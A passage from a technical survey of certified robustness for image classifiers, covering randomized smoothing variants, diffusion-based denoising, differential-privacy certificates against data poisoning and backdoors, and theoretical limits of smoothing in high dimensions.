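Lyu and colleagues first built a test in which the mask should be useful by placing CIFAR-10 images near the edges of larger background photographs unrelated to the correct label. The table shows accuracy at σ = 1.0 without an attack. The fixed mask is the same for every image, and UniCR chooses the shape of the noise during training.

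| Width of the whole image | Ordinary smoothing | Fixed mask | UniCR | Adaptive mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels (no background) | 48.0% | 47.3% | 46.1% | 49.3% |
| 48 pixels | 42.5% | 45.1% | 44.3% | 47.6% |
| 64 pixels | 41.3% | 40.0% | 42.2% | 50.4% |
| 96 pixels | 33.8% | 36.9% | 41.3% | 56.3% |

The adaptive mask made little difference without a background, but at 96 pixels it was 15 percentage points ahead of the best alternative. Its accuracy rose with the width of the image. This does not show that larger images are easier to protect, because for the same σ and the same probabilities, the certified L-infinity radius at 96 pixels is a third of the radius at 32. The results come from only 200 test images, although the researchers trained each model three times.

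The second test used face photographs from the CelebA collection, and the task was to decide whether the person's mouth was slightly open. The researchers cropped the photographs at random so that the mouth appeared in different places, which made a fixed mask useless. At σ = 0.5, the adaptive mask raised accuracy from 91.0% to 94.3% and raised certified accuracy at an L-infinity size of 0.004 from 45.0% to 79.3%. That size is about one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

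Both tests favour the method, because most of each image is irrelevant to the task. The gains were small on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where the object often fills much of the frame. Certified accuracy rose from 48.9% to 50.5% for changes of size 0.001 at σ = 0.5, and from 21.7% to 23.1% for changes of size 0.005 at σ = 1.0. The first certificate has little practical value, because a change of 0.001 is only about a quarter of a brightness step, too small to store in an ordinary image file. The second covers changes of one step.

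The method also takes about twice as long. Certifying a small CIFAR-10 image took 26 seconds, compared with 12 for ordinary smoothing.

### Guided denoising with a privacy budget

The composition rule above needs the noise level of every step in advance. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* removes this restriction for a multi-step defence based on a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

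Defenders had already used diffusion models to clean up the noisy copies in randomized smoothing. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues added noise to the image, removed it with a single step of a diffusion model, and classified the result. DensePure, by Chaowei Xiao and colleagues, uses many denoising steps and can take a vote over several cleaned versions. Both methods use the original image only once, when they add the noise. Everything after that is post-processing, so Cohen's formula applies unchanged.

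The adaptive method looks at the original image repeatedly. It starts from pure noise, and at each step the diffusion model predicts what the finished image will look like. The defence then moves this prediction towards the real image x, replacing the prediction x̂ with

(1 − s) · x̂ + s · x,

where s sets the strength of the guidance. It mixes the result with the current noisy image and adds fresh Gaussian noise. A blurred shape thus gradually becomes a detailed picture that resembles the original.

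The fresh noise makes each step a Gaussian mechanism. If the guided prediction enters the mixture with weight c, the real image has a weight of s · c. If the fresh noise on a pixel has standard deviation σₜ, then a change of size r to that pixel gives μ = r · s · c/σₜ for the step. But the diffusion model sets σₜ itself, separately for each pixel and based on the image so far, so nobody can know the total of the squared μ values before the process starts.

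A privacy filter solves this problem by enforcing a fixed budget. The defender sets the budget for each pixel to 1/σ², where σ is the noise level used in the certificate. Each guided step uses (s · c/σₜ)² of the budget. With σ = 2, for example, the budget is 0.25. If each step uses 0.09, the defence can take two full steps, then a weaker one that uses the remaining 0.07. After that, it does not use the real image again. As long as the total stays within the budget, the whole process satisfies r/σ-GDP for an attack of L2 size r. Cohen's formula then gives the same certificate as if the defence had used the image once, with noise σ.

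The printed algorithm starts the budget at 1/σ, but the proof requires 1/σ². This is probably a misprint. If the code also used 1/σ, though, the defence would have added too little noise in the tests with σ above 1, and its certificates for those tests would be too large.

Filters of this type are not valid for every form of f-DP. Tran and colleagues prove that the natural generalization, which combines the curves of the steps so far and stops before the result falls below a chosen limit, can fail. Suppose the curves of two options for the second step cross, so that one option reveals more at low false-alarm rates and the other reveals more at high rates. A process that picks between them after seeing the first output can reveal more overall than either option would if fixed in advance. The filter misses this extra leak because it checks only the option that was picked.

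Gaussian curves with different values of μ never cross, so the Gaussian filter is valid. However, Tran and colleagues found that the general filter fails even for Gaussian noise applied to a random sample of the records, which is the standard way to train networks privately. An adaptive defence with a different type of noise would therefore need its own proof.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* reports tests on 250 ImageNet images, using 20 denoising steps and a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on ordinary images. The table shows the share of images that each defence classified correctly and certified with a radius above zero.

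| Defence | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One denoising step (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues) | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| DensePure, one vote | 57.6% | 40.0% | 25.6% |
| DensePure, five votes | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| Adaptive, one vote | 58.8% | 40.8% | 27.6% |
| Adaptive, five votes | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |
| Adaptive, one final denoising step | 61.2% | 44.8% | 31.2% |

In the last row, the defence removes all remaining noise in one step once its budget runs out. The other adaptive versions continue with ordinary denoising steps, which add randomness and make the labels less consistent. Voting reduces this randomness but takes more computation.

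One-step denoising did best at σ = 1.0. At σ = 1.5 and σ = 2.0, the adaptive method with five votes did best, but it beat DensePure with five votes by only three and two images, compared with 21 and 13 for one-step denoising. With one vote, the adaptive method's lead over one-step denoising narrowed at larger radii.

The differences between noise levels may come from the detail that guided denoising adds. When the budget runs out, its image is more detailed than the starting point of the one-step method, but some of that detail is the diffusion model's guesswork. With little noise, one step is usually enough to recover the image, so the guesses add nothing. With more noise, they can help the classifier, but a wrong guess can also turn a blurred dog into a sharp picture of a cat.

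## Privacy for the training data: poisoning, backdoors and test-time robustness

The certificates so far protect the features of a test image. Differential privacy can also protect the training records, which gives robustness against attackers who tamper with them. Which attacks a guarantee covers depends on which inputs count as neighbours.

| What the guarantee protects | Neighbouring inputs | Attack it addresses |
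|---|---|---|
| Features of a test input | two versions of one image, a small distance apart | adversarial examples |
| Training records | two training sets that differ in one record, or in all the records of one user | data poisoning |
| Both together | two pairs of a training set and a test image, with a few different records and a slightly different image | backdoor attacks |

A poisoning attacker might add mislabelled messages to the training data of a spam filter. A backdoor attacker changes the test input as well as the training data. If the attacker puts a yellow square on some training images of trucks and labels them "car", the network may learn to classify any image with the square as a car.

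### How private training limits poisoning

The standard method for training a network privately is DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent. At each step, DP-SGD picks a random batch of records and computes a gradient for each one, which shows how to change the network's weights to reduce the loss on that record. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, adds the gradients together, and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C before updating the weights. A single record can therefore shift each update only slightly, and the noise hides most of that shift.

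Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a limit on poisoning. Their attacker knows the whole training set D and the training algorithm, but not the random noise, and can change, add or delete up to k records. A cost function measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. Let J(D) be the average cost over the randomness of training. If the cost is never negative and the training satisfies ε-differential privacy, then for every poisoned training set D′

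J(D′) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D).

The proof uses the same argument as PixelDP's bound on expected scores, once for each changed record.

An attacker who wants to cause errors can likewise raise the expected error rate by a factor of at most e^(kε). The table shows this limit for a model with a 2% error rate and ε = 0.1.

| Changed records | Factor | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.2% |
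| 10 | 2.7 | 5.4% |
| 20 | 7.4 | 15% |
| 30 | 20 | 40% |
| 50 | 148 | no useful limit |

With 50 poisoned records, the bound exceeds 100%. Applying the theorem to the model's accuracy guarantees only that accuracy stays above 0.6%. The size of the training set doesn't appear in the formula, so for a fixed ε, 50 poisoned records weaken the guarantee as much in a set of a million as in one of a thousand. A larger set helps only because it usually allows a smaller ε at the same accuracy.

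The bound also implies that an attacker must change at least (1/ε) · ln τ records to cut the cost by a factor of τ. A tenfold cut takes at least 24 records at ε = 0.1 and at least 3 at ε = 1.

These limits are weaker when δ is above zero, as it is for DP-SGD. Ma and colleagues then need the cost to have an upper limit, and the lower bound on the attacker's cost can reach zero, whereas with δ = 0 it shrinks but stays positive. For example, if costs range from 0 to 1, the starting cost is 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the theorem no longer rules out complete success once the attacker changes 40 records at δ = 0.001, or 86 at δ = 0.00001.

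Ma and colleagues also built attacks on two simpler private learners. One adds noise to the loss function before training, and the other adds it to the finished model. The attacks pick k records and use gradient descent to adjust their features and labels. They worked when k was large enough, but they did less damage than the theorem allows. Ma and colleagues suggest that privacy may protect better than their theory predicts. But the attacks give only a lower bound on the possible damage, so a better attack might close part of the gap.

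These limits all apply to an average over many possible training runs. PixelDP can estimate its averages by running one network a few hundred times, but here each new draw of noise requires training another model. An organisation that trains a single private model has a guarantee about how likely a bad outcome is, but that outcome could still happen. However, unlike a PixelDP network, the finished model needs no noise when it makes predictions.

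### Malicious users in federated learning

In federated learning, many users train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. In each round, the server sends the current model to some users, who train it on their own data and return their updates. Poisoning is a particular concern because a malicious user can alter the data, the labels or the update. Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's Siri already use privately trained federated models.

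In *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) credit Ma and colleagues with first showing that private learners resist poisoning, and extend the result to federated learning. In the user-level version, the server limits each user's update to a maximum length, sums the updates, adds Gaussian noise and averages the result. Neighbouring data sets differ in all of one user's data in this version, and in a single record in the instance-level version.

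The group privacy formula for k users is

(kε, δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)).

If the guarantee for one user has ε = 0.5, the guarantee for four malicious users together has ε = 2 and a δ 9.8 times as large. The guarantee holds for every poisoning strategy because it limits the influence of anything a user might send.

Xie and colleagues give two guarantees, certified attack inefficacy and certified prediction. The first is a lower bound on the attacker's cost, as in Ma and colleagues' theorem. The second is that the label for a given test input stays the same whatever the k malicious users do. They tested both on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of tweets, using five types of attack. More privacy always improved certified attack inefficacy, but it improved certified prediction only up to a point, because too much noise made the model less accurate.

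Under PixelDP's robustness condition, lowering ε can reduce the number of malicious users a prediction is safe against, because the extra noise can bring the top two scores closer together. With δ = 0, a prediction is safe against k malicious users if the top expected score is more than e^(2kε) times the runner-up's. For scores of 0.7 and 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the prediction is safe against up to 6 malicious users. Halving ε would raise this to 12 if the scores stayed the same, but if the extra noise changed them to 0.45 and 0.35, the limit would fall to 2.

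Xie and colleagues also found that a model can tolerate fewer attackers when its users have very different data, again because accuracy falls. For similar reasons, two private training methods with the same ε and δ can give different certificates, so the privacy parameters alone do not determine a model's robustness.

### Backdoor certificates from privacy profiles

Poisoning certificates are valid only if the test image is unaltered, and ordinary smoothing certificates only if the attacker did not influence training. A backdoor attacker violates both conditions. Two papers from 2026 address this by treating training and prediction as one randomized computation that takes both the training set and the test image as input.

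*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* combines random training with Gaussian noise on the test image. It computes a privacy profile for each part, which gives the smallest δ for every ε, and combines them numerically. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the top label and the runner-up, the prediction is safe when

max e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1,

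where each maximum runs over all values of ε. The first term is the lowest probability that the top label can have after the attack. The second is the lowest combined probability of all labels except the runner-up. If they add up to more than 1, the top label must still be ahead.

One way to randomize the training is Deep Partition Aggregation, an earlier defence that splits the training data into N separate parts and trains a network on each. The networks then vote on the label. Changing R records affects at most R of the networks, so a network picked at random has a probability of at most R/N of being compromised. If δ_b is the profile of the noise on the test image, the profile of the whole system is

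δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_b(ε).

A compromised network may produce any output, but the test noise still limits an unaffected one. Suppose there are 100 networks and 90% of all votes, counted over networks and noisy copies, go to one label. The table shows how changes to the training data reduce the L2 perturbation of the test image that the system can certify against.

| Changed training records | Certified size for the test image |
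|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28σ |
| 10 | 1.08σ |
| 20 | 0.83σ |
| 30 | 0.50σ |
| 40 | 0 |

By poisoning 40 records, an attacker could turn a 90–10 vote into a tie without changing the test image, which would leave no vote margin for the test-time guarantee.

The other option is DP-SGD, where a poisoned record affects a training step only if it lands in that step's random batch. Exact calculations have to account for how many poisoned records each batch contains. The method also treats every combination of added and removed records separately, which means checking R + 1 cases for R changes. Combining them first would give a valid but smaller certificate.

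A rough estimate shows what matters. The paper reports that in its experiments, a step with batch probability γ and noise level σ behaved much like plain Gaussian noise of level σ/γ. The composition rule for Gaussian differential privacy then suggests that T steps can certify about

R ≈ σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁) / (γ√T)

changed records if the test image is unaltered. With σ = 5, γ = 0.01, T = 800 and p₁ = 0.9, this is about 22 records. Training for four times as many steps would halve it, so the defender has to stop early or add more noise, and both can reduce accuracy.

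The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 8 to 10 passes through the training data for DP-SGD. In the tests of poisoning alone, the new analysis certified more images than one based on Rényi divergence. An earlier certificate by Liu and colleagues also used Rényi divergence, but according to the paper, its calculation ignored how sensitivity grows with the number of changed records. This omission can lead the bound to certify more than it should, so the comparison also included a corrected version.

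### Backdoor certificates from noisy samples

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* randomizes the data and leaves the training algorithm alone. Each run has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the training examples.
2. Add noise to the features of each sampled example and, if wanted, replace some labels at random.
3. Train a network on the result.
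4. Add noise to the test image and let the network classify it.

The defender repeats this to train 10,000 networks for MNIST or 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and averages their predictions. The certificate covers an attacker who changes the features of a limited number of training examples, each by a limited amount, and perturbs the test image. It can also cover changed labels, but not added or deleted examples.

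Sampling helps because it leaves most altered examples out of any given network's training set. Suppose an attacker alters 600 of the 60,000 MNIST training images and the test image, each by an L2 distance of 1. A random sample of 100 training images contains one altered image on average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the clean and attacked inputs for a network with one altered training image are √2/0.5, or 2.8, standard deviations apart. Without sampling, they are √601/0.5, or 49, standard deviations apart, and the two noise distributions barely overlap.

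The proof calculates a divergence for each possible number of altered images in the sample and weights it by the probability of that number. This avoids analysing every possible sample separately.

Earlier methods used only part of this information. Plain bagging, which relies on sampling alone, assumes that a single altered example in the sample could ruin the network, however small the alteration. RAB adds Gaussian noise to the whole training set but does not sample. BagFlip combines sampling with noise, but its certificates limit only the number of features the attacker changes, not the size of the changes. The new framework gives the same certificates as bagging and BagFlip for the attacks they cover, and also covers changes measured in the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms.

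The largest gain was over RAB. On a version of MNIST with only two digits, with L2 changes of size 1 to both training and test images, RAB could certify nothing useful once the attacker had altered more than 0.5% of the training set. The new method still had a certified accuracy above 45% when 2% was altered. This is not yet a useful level of protection, because a program that always answers "1" would be right about half the time on this task, and no attack could change its answer.

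The advantage over plain bagging also shrinks quickly as the permitted changes grow. On full MNIST, the certificate for L2 changes of size 2 was almost the same as for unlimited changes. Noise on the labels helped only in two-class tasks. An image keeps much of its information when every pixel is slightly noisy, but its label is the network's only training target.

### Does private training stop adversarial examples?

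Training a network with differential privacy does not guarantee that it resists adversarial examples, even though PixelDP uses differential privacy to stop them. Private training limits how much the answer for a fixed image can change when a training record changes. An adversarial example changes the image rather than the training set, and the privacy inequality does not limit how much a model's answers can differ between two images.

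Differential privacy for the training data does not guarantee robustness at test time. Suppose a training program ignores its data and always returns the single-pixel classifier that switches from "dark" to "light" at a brightness of 0.5. The classifier reveals nothing about any training record, so the program satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0. But an attacker can change the classifier's output at a brightness of 0.49 by adding 0.01.

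Robustness to adversarial examples does not imply privacy for the training data either. A training program could return a classifier that labels every image "light" if Anna's record is in the training set and "dark" if it is not. This classifier is perfectly robust because no change to an image can change the label, but a single query reveals whether her record was used.

DP-SGD limits the gradients with respect to the network's weights and adds noise to them. This might still help incidentally, but it does not prevent the trained network from being highly sensitive to its input pixels.

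Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, compared DP-SGD networks with their own defence, which combines privacy with adversarial training, under four white-box attacks. On MNIST at ε = 0.2, the DP-SGD networks were on average about 62 percentage points less accurate under attack. On CIFAR-10 the gap was about 15 points. Private training alone gave much less protection, but the tests don't show that privacy made the networks more fragile, because at an ε as small as 0.2 the training noise can make a network inaccurate even without an attack.

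In 2020, Nurislam Tursynbek and colleagues compared private and ordinary networks and reported that private training can make networks more vulnerable in some settings. In 2021, Franziska Boenisch and colleagues also found private networks to be less robust than ordinary ones, and observed that poorly chosen training parameters can cause gradient masking. A private network may therefore withstand a gradient attack for the same reason a distilled one did, and a developer who tests it only with such attacks could easily mistake this for a benefit of privacy.

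### Both guarantees in one network

Adversarial training makes it harder to protect both the training records and the test inputs, because adversarial examples made from private records can reveal more about those records.

StoBatch, a method by Phan and colleagues, first adds Laplace noise to the training images. It then makes its adversarial examples from the noisy images, so the post-processing property of differential privacy covers them. It also adds noise to the first hidden layer and to the part of the loss that uses the true labels. StoBatch draws this noise once and keeps each record in the same batch throughout training, so according to the privacy analysis, the total ε does not grow with the number of training steps, unlike in DP-SGD.

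At test time, StoBatch uses noise at the input and at the hidden layer to certify predictions in the manner of PixelDP. If the input noise alone would protect against perturbations of size κ and the layer noise alone against size φ, the two together protect against

κφ/(κ + φ).

This follows from basic composition. A perturbation of size 1 uses 1/κ of the permitted privacy loss at the input and 1/φ at the layer, and these shares add. The combined size is smaller than either size alone. For κ = φ = 0.2, it is 0.1.

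Combining the two sources can help only if it separates the classes better. StoBatch multiplies their scores. If each source gives scores of 0.7 and 0.2, the products are 0.49 and 0.04, so the ratio between the classes rises from 3.5 to 12.25. This increase exactly offsets the loss, so combining two equally informative sources under this rule produces no net gain or loss.

The table shows results under L-infinity attacks. SecureSGD is an earlier combination of PixelDP and DP-SGD. The figures for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet are averages over six attack sizes and up to 2,000 attack steps.

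| Test | StoBatch | SecureSGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST at ε = 0.2, accuracy under attack | 82.7% | 41.6% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack | 45.3% | 29.1% |
| CIFAR-10, certified accuracy | 42.6% | 19.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under attack | 29.8% | 9.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, certified accuracy | 28.3% | 8.7% |

On MNIST, PixelDP had higher certified accuracy than StoBatch for attacks of size up to 0.2. Phan and colleagues attribute this to PixelDP not having to protect the training data. StoBatch did better for attacks of size 0.3 and above.

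The certified accuracy figures for CIFAR-10 are surprisingly high. Pixels in these tests run from −1 to 1, so the six attack sizes correspond to between 6 and 64 steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale. The best students in Lee and Chung's experiments, which did not protect their training data, kept about 50% accuracy against attacks of only 8 steps, and that accuracy was not certified. Certifying almost the same accuracy for a private network against far larger attacks would be a remarkable advance, so the result needs independent confirmation.

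A later method, DP-CERT, modifies DP-SGD to include the noisy training that randomized smoothing needs. The two guarantees remain separate, with DP-SGD protecting the training records and smoothing certifying the predictions.

### Privacy from a robustness certificate

*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives privacy from robustness, the reverse of PixelDP's approach. If a certificate proves that every input within a distance R of x gets the same label, then someone who sees only the label cannot tell which of those inputs the user submitted. This protects the query, such as a patient's details, rather than the training data.

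An input x has (R, α)-Robust Privacy if, with probability at least 1 − α, the classifier gives the same label to every x′ closer to x than R. The effect on privacy can be described as a game in which an adversary picks some x′ within that distance, a referee secretly chooses x or x′ and reveals its label, and the adversary guesses which one was chosen. When the labels are the same, the adversary can only guess at random, so the chance of a correct guess is at most 1/2 + α/2, or 50.5% for α = 0.01.

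The proof is short because the definition already contains most of the conclusion. The definition also gives a weaker guarantee than differential privacy, which must hold for every pair of neighbours, because R depends on the input. Someone whose details lie close to the decision boundary, where a label reveals most, gets a very small R or none at all. An ordinary classifier without noise also satisfies the definition for any input far from its boundary.

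Jin and colleagues used Cohen and colleagues' smoothing to enlarge these regions. In one experiment, a classifier predicted from medical and insurance records whether a person was at high risk. The attacker knew the prediction was "high risk" and knew everything about the person except their age. By trying different ages with the other details fixed, the attacker could find the lowest age, between 0 and 60, that still gave this prediction.

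| Noise σ | Median range of possible ages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 23.5 years | 100% |
| 0.6 | 27.7 years | 92.9% |
| 1.0 | 30.0 years | 84.2% |

The protection widened the range by 6.5 years at most, while lowering accuracy by 16 percentage points. The researchers note that the true gain may be larger, because the search stopped at age 60. Using 5,000 noisy copies instead of 1,000 improved both privacy and accuracy, but each prediction required more computation.

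Another experiment tested model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs a typical training image for a class. The target was a network that recognised 1,000 celebrities. The attacker started with a synthetic face, made small changes to it and chose the next changes based on whether the network's label changed. A second face-recognition network judged whether the result resembled the right person.

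| Defence | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |
| DP-SGD, least noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| Random replacement of 5% of labels | 95.4% | 71% |

Smoothing with σ = 0.1 cut the attack's success rate to 4%. Jin and colleagues say smoothing outperformed DP-SGD because the attack relies on information leaked by how labels respond to small changes in the query, which private training does not limit.

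However, the comparison provides little evidence about meaningful differential privacy, because the DP-SGD networks had ε values between 3 million and 115 million, at which the formal guarantee is empty. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that smaller values would have reduced accuracy too much.

The attack also wasn't adapted to the defence. It used its developers' recommended settings, and it relies on small changes that flip the label. Smoothing makes such flips rarer, much as distillation removed the gradients that the JSMA needed. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could try larger changes, and the certificate would not rule out success, because it covers one label at a time and does not limit what an attacker can learn from many queries.

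Jin and colleagues tested distillation as a way to steal a model. The attacker sent many inputs to a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier and trained a copy on its labels. More smoothing noise made both the copy and the original less accurate, so at least part of the protection came from the original's loss of accuracy.

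## What a certificate does and does not guarantee

A randomized smoothing certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of a single input, measured in one norm. Sampling error can make a certificate false. At the usual failure rate of up to 0.1% per image, a defender who certifies 10,000 images may get about ten false certificates.

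The certificate does not guarantee that the label is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always assigns the same class a probability of 0.75. Cohen's formula certifies every image at a radius of 0.67σ, even though the classifier mislabels most of them. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correctly labelled images, but it requires the true labels, which a deployed system does not have.

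### Converting between norms

The radius of a certificate in one norm must be converted before it applies to attacks measured in another. For example, an L2 certificate of radius R covers L-infinity attacks only up to size R/√d, where d is the number of features. The table shows the L2 radius needed to cover several attacks, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Attack | MNIST (784 values) | CIFAR-10 (3,072) | ImageNet at 224 × 224 (150,528) |
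|---|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by 1/255, one brightness step | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.52 |
| Every value changes by 8/255 | 0.88 | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| Every value changes by 0.1 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 38.8 |
| One value changes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fast gradient sign tests on distilled MNIST networks used an L-infinity size of 0.3. To cover all perturbations of a third that size, 0.1, an L2 certificate needs a radius of 2.8. PixelDP falls far short of this, since its MNIST network did little better than guessing when built for a radius of 1.0.

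An L2 certificate also covers L1 attacks up to the same size, because the L2 size of a change is never larger than its L1 size. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 certificate with a radius below 1 does not cover turning a single black pixel white. Cullen and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit such mismatches by choosing a norm that the certificate covers badly.

### Limits in high dimensions

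Three papers from 2020 showed that smoothing cannot avoid the factor of √d for L-infinity attacks, whatever the noise distribution, if the certificate uses only the label probabilities under noise. Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other noise distributions would give similarly natural guarantees for other norms.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) give a short proof in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*. Suppose the defender adds independent noise to each of d features, drawn from the same symmetric distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose also that the classifier looks only at the sum of the features and outputs "car" if the sum is below a threshold and "truck" if it is above. The noise partly cancels out, so the standard deviation of the sum is only σ√d. An attacker who raises every feature by s raises the sum by s · d. As d grows,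 the attacker's effect on the sum grows faster than the noise, so a smaller change to each feature is enough to flip the label.

Suppose 99% of the noisy copies get the label "car". Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity can be far from its average, so the threshold is at most 7.07σ√d above the original sum. The attacker can reach it with an s of at most 7.07σ/√d, and no certificate based on these probabilities alone can be larger than that. Gaussian noise already gives a certificate of 2.33σ/√d, so another distribution could improve on it by a factor of about three at most.

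The proof assumes that the noise is independent and identically distributed across features. It also uses an unrealistic worst-case classifier that only adds up pixels. But the defender cannot rule out this classifier from the label frequencies alone, so the certificate must cover it.

Certifying a change of 8/255 on ImageNet's large images, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 for the top two classes, would require independent noise with a standard deviation of at least 8.6. Pixel values range only from 0 to 1, so this noise would make the image unrecognisable.

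Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independence. They argue that noise can protect every possible classifier only if a permitted perturbation barely changes the noise's distribution, since otherwise some classifier could tell the shifted noise from the original and change its label. They prove that for L-infinity attacks, this requires the variance of the noise to grow in proportion to d on at least 99% of the features.

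They conclude that dividing an L2 radius by √d is almost the best way to certify L-infinity robustness with smoothing. This is true of the growth rate, but the constants in their theorem are loose. In the ImageNet example, the theorem requires a noise level of only about 0.6, while the Gaussian method needs 18, so their result alone doesn't rule out a large improvement from noise that is correlated between pixels.

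Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, prove the most general limit, which is that label probabilities alone cannot certify useful accuracy at L-infinity radii beyond the order of 1/√d, even if the noise distribution can vary arbitrarily with the input. For L1 attacks, however, they found that replacing Laplace noise with uniform noise raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 40% to 49% at a radius of 1, and from 14% to 25% at a radius of 4.

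Researchers also describe a curse of dimensionality for L2 attacks. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound by Wu and colleagues, which limits the L2 radius to about 5/√d times the length of a typical noise vector for a large class of noise distributions. For Gaussian noise, this length is about σ√d, so the limit stays near 5σ for images of any size and doesn't force the radius to shrink at a fixed σ.

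### Using more information about the network

Double sampling avoids these limits by also using the network's accuracy under a second type of noise. For two-class problems, Li and colleagues prove that an ideal second noise distribution would give the exact distance to the smoothed classifier's nearest adversarial example. However, this distribution would have to cover exactly the region that the network assigns to one class, and nobody knows that region for a real network.

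Their more practical result is a certified L2 radius that grows with √d. It requires the network to make no mistakes on, for example, the shorter half of all Gaussian noise vectors. If d is large enough, a suitable type of noise then certifies a radius of at least 0.02σ√d, which is 7.8σ for an ImageNet image with 150,528 values. The corresponding L-infinity radius stays at 0.02σ however large the image is.

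No finite number of tests can show that a network never makes a mistake. In simulations by Li and colleagues, sampling error quickly suppressed the growth with d. The measured gains were modest. For a network trained on noisy images, double sampling raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 13.7% to 18.7% at an L2 radius of 2. Standard Gaussian smoothing with the best training methods still did as well or slightly better.

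A defender can also reduce the number of dimensions. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) projects images into a lower-dimensional space before adding noise, which removes features that matter little statistically but can be exploited by attackers. Earlier defences had used similar projections without a proof. The certified region extends much further in the directions that the projection removes. But an attacker can put the whole perturbation into the remaining directions, so the distance to the nearest adversarial example may not increase.

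### Noise, accuracy and cost

As with PixelDP, a smaller σ adds less noise, which keeps accuracy high but limits the radius that can be certified. With 10,000 noisy copies and a failure rate of 0.1%, the largest certifiable radius is 3.2σ, or 0.8 at σ = 0.25.

Diffusion models have eased this tradeoff. Early smoothed classifiers had to learn to recognise noisy images themselves. The one-step method of Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues can use a large diffusion model and a large classifier that were both already trained for other purposes.

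*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses this method as its baseline and tries to avoid a single σ for all images. Its defence first uses a small network to pick a noise level for the image, then smooths the classifier with that level. To stop an attacker from changing the noise level, the defence also smooths the first network and certifies that its choice stays the same within some radius. The certified radius for the whole prediction is the smaller of the radii for the noise level and the label. For example, if the noise level is certified up to 0.9 and the label up to 1.2, the whole prediction is certified up to 0.9. The failure probabilities of the two certificates add up, so each gets half of the permitted 0.1%.

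The first network is trained on soft labels, which are calculated from the certified radius of each training image at every available noise level. An image with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 gets a label of about (0.14, 0.71, 0.14), while one with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 gets (0.32, 0.36, 0.32). The second label is nearly even because choosing the wrong noise level for that image reduces its certified radius by only 0.1.

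The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet. Multiscale is an earlier method that also adapts the noise to the image.

| Method | No attack | L2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step diffusion, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| One-step diffusion, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
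| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Dual smoothing beat Multiscale at the three middle radii. But a fixed noise level of 0.5 did better than dual smoothing at every radius up to 1.5, even though Sun and colleagues had further trained only the classifier in their own method. Similarly, on CIFAR-10, the fixed level of 0.5 certified 49.5% of images at a radius of 0.5, while dual smoothing certified 45.3%. At a radius of 2, dual smoothing certified 6.7% and the fixed level could certify none. Dual smoothing is therefore most useful to a defender who wants some certificates at both small and large radii.

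Certified accuracy has improved considerably since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1. Much of the gain probably comes from larger networks. The newer tests use a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million.

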